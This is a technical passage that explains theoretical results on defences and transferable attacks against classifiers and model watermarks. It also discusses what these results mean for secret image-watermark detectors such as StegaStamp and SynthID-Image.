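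For classifiers of VC dimension *d*, Głuch and colleagues proved that a defence exists even against attackers with unlimited computing power, provided the defender can efficiently find the classifier that best fits a set of examples. The defender trains on *N* = *d* log² *d*/ε³ examples and publishes the resulting classifier. When a batch of *N* queries arrives, an earlier algorithm called Rejectron marks those on which the classifier may be unreliable. The defender raises the alarm if Rejectron marks more than 2ε/3 of the queries. Otherwise, with high probability, the classifier is wrong on at most a further ε/2 of them, so the total error rate stays below 2ε.

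This is far from a practical image verifier. With *d* = 1,000 and ε = 1%, the defender needs tens of billions of examples and queries, and large neural networks can have a much higher VC dimension. The guarantee also covers only the error rate for the whole batch, so it would still hold if the defender accepted one forgery among billions of ordinary images, even though one may be enough for the forger.

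Głuch and colleagues also describe a watermark, for some tasks of bounded VC dimension, that is meant to stop thieves with little time. Their example has 100*d*² possible inputs, of which only *d* are positive. The owner draws about *d*/ε examples and trains a classifier to label a few of the positive inputs as negative. Half the time, the owner sends the thief these mislabeled inputs, and otherwise sends random ones. A thief limited to *d*/100 steps cannot tell the two apart, and avoids exposure at most 56% of the time. But with ε = 10%, the owner has about a thousand times the thief's resources, ignoring constant factors.

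The uniqueness proof for this watermark appears to have a gap. It assumes that an independently trained classifier will be as accurate on the planted inputs as on random ones. But every planted input is positive, and such a classifier will have seen hardly any of them in training. It would probably label them negative, as the stolen model does, and so trigger verification.

### Applying the theorem to a secret verifier

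The watermarks in the theorem resemble the trigger images used to prove ownership of a model. To apply the theorem to a detector of image watermarks, we have to treat deciding whether an image is marked as the task and the verification model as Bob's classifier. Keeping the verifier's weights secret then has limited value, because secrecy cannot stop a transferable attack if the task has one, and the defender can publish the main classifier if the task has a defence.

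In the version by Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss, the defender publishes the classifier and the general form of the alarm rule, but still hides the random choices that determine how the rule checks an input. This is similar to MagNet's secret choice of an autoencoder, which Carlini and Wagner defeated, but the proof covers only attackers with far fewer resources than the defender.

We do not know which case applies to StegaStamp, SynthID-Image or any other real detector. The proof shows that a winning strategy exists among all programs of a given size, but searching through them is infeasible. Głuch and colleagues suggest replacing these programs with neural networks and using methods for solving large games to look for an attack or a defence. They expect to find defences for classification tasks in safety-critical settings, because they suspect that few practical tasks have the cryptographic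 hardness a transferable attack requires.

Watermarks may be an exception, since some deliberately contain it. Tripwire-WM does so through its pseudorandom code, but nobody without the key can learn to recognise the mark from examples, so the theorem does not apply. The theorem also does not directly cover SPRINT, whose attackers cannot obtain labelled examples of the secret task.

Even if a detector's task did have a transferable attack, the attack might not produce forgeries. The definition counts every wrong answer, so an attack could succeed entirely by making the detector miss real watermarks. It also lets Alice choose her inputs, so a forger who wants to discredit a particular photograph may still find no suitable change to it.
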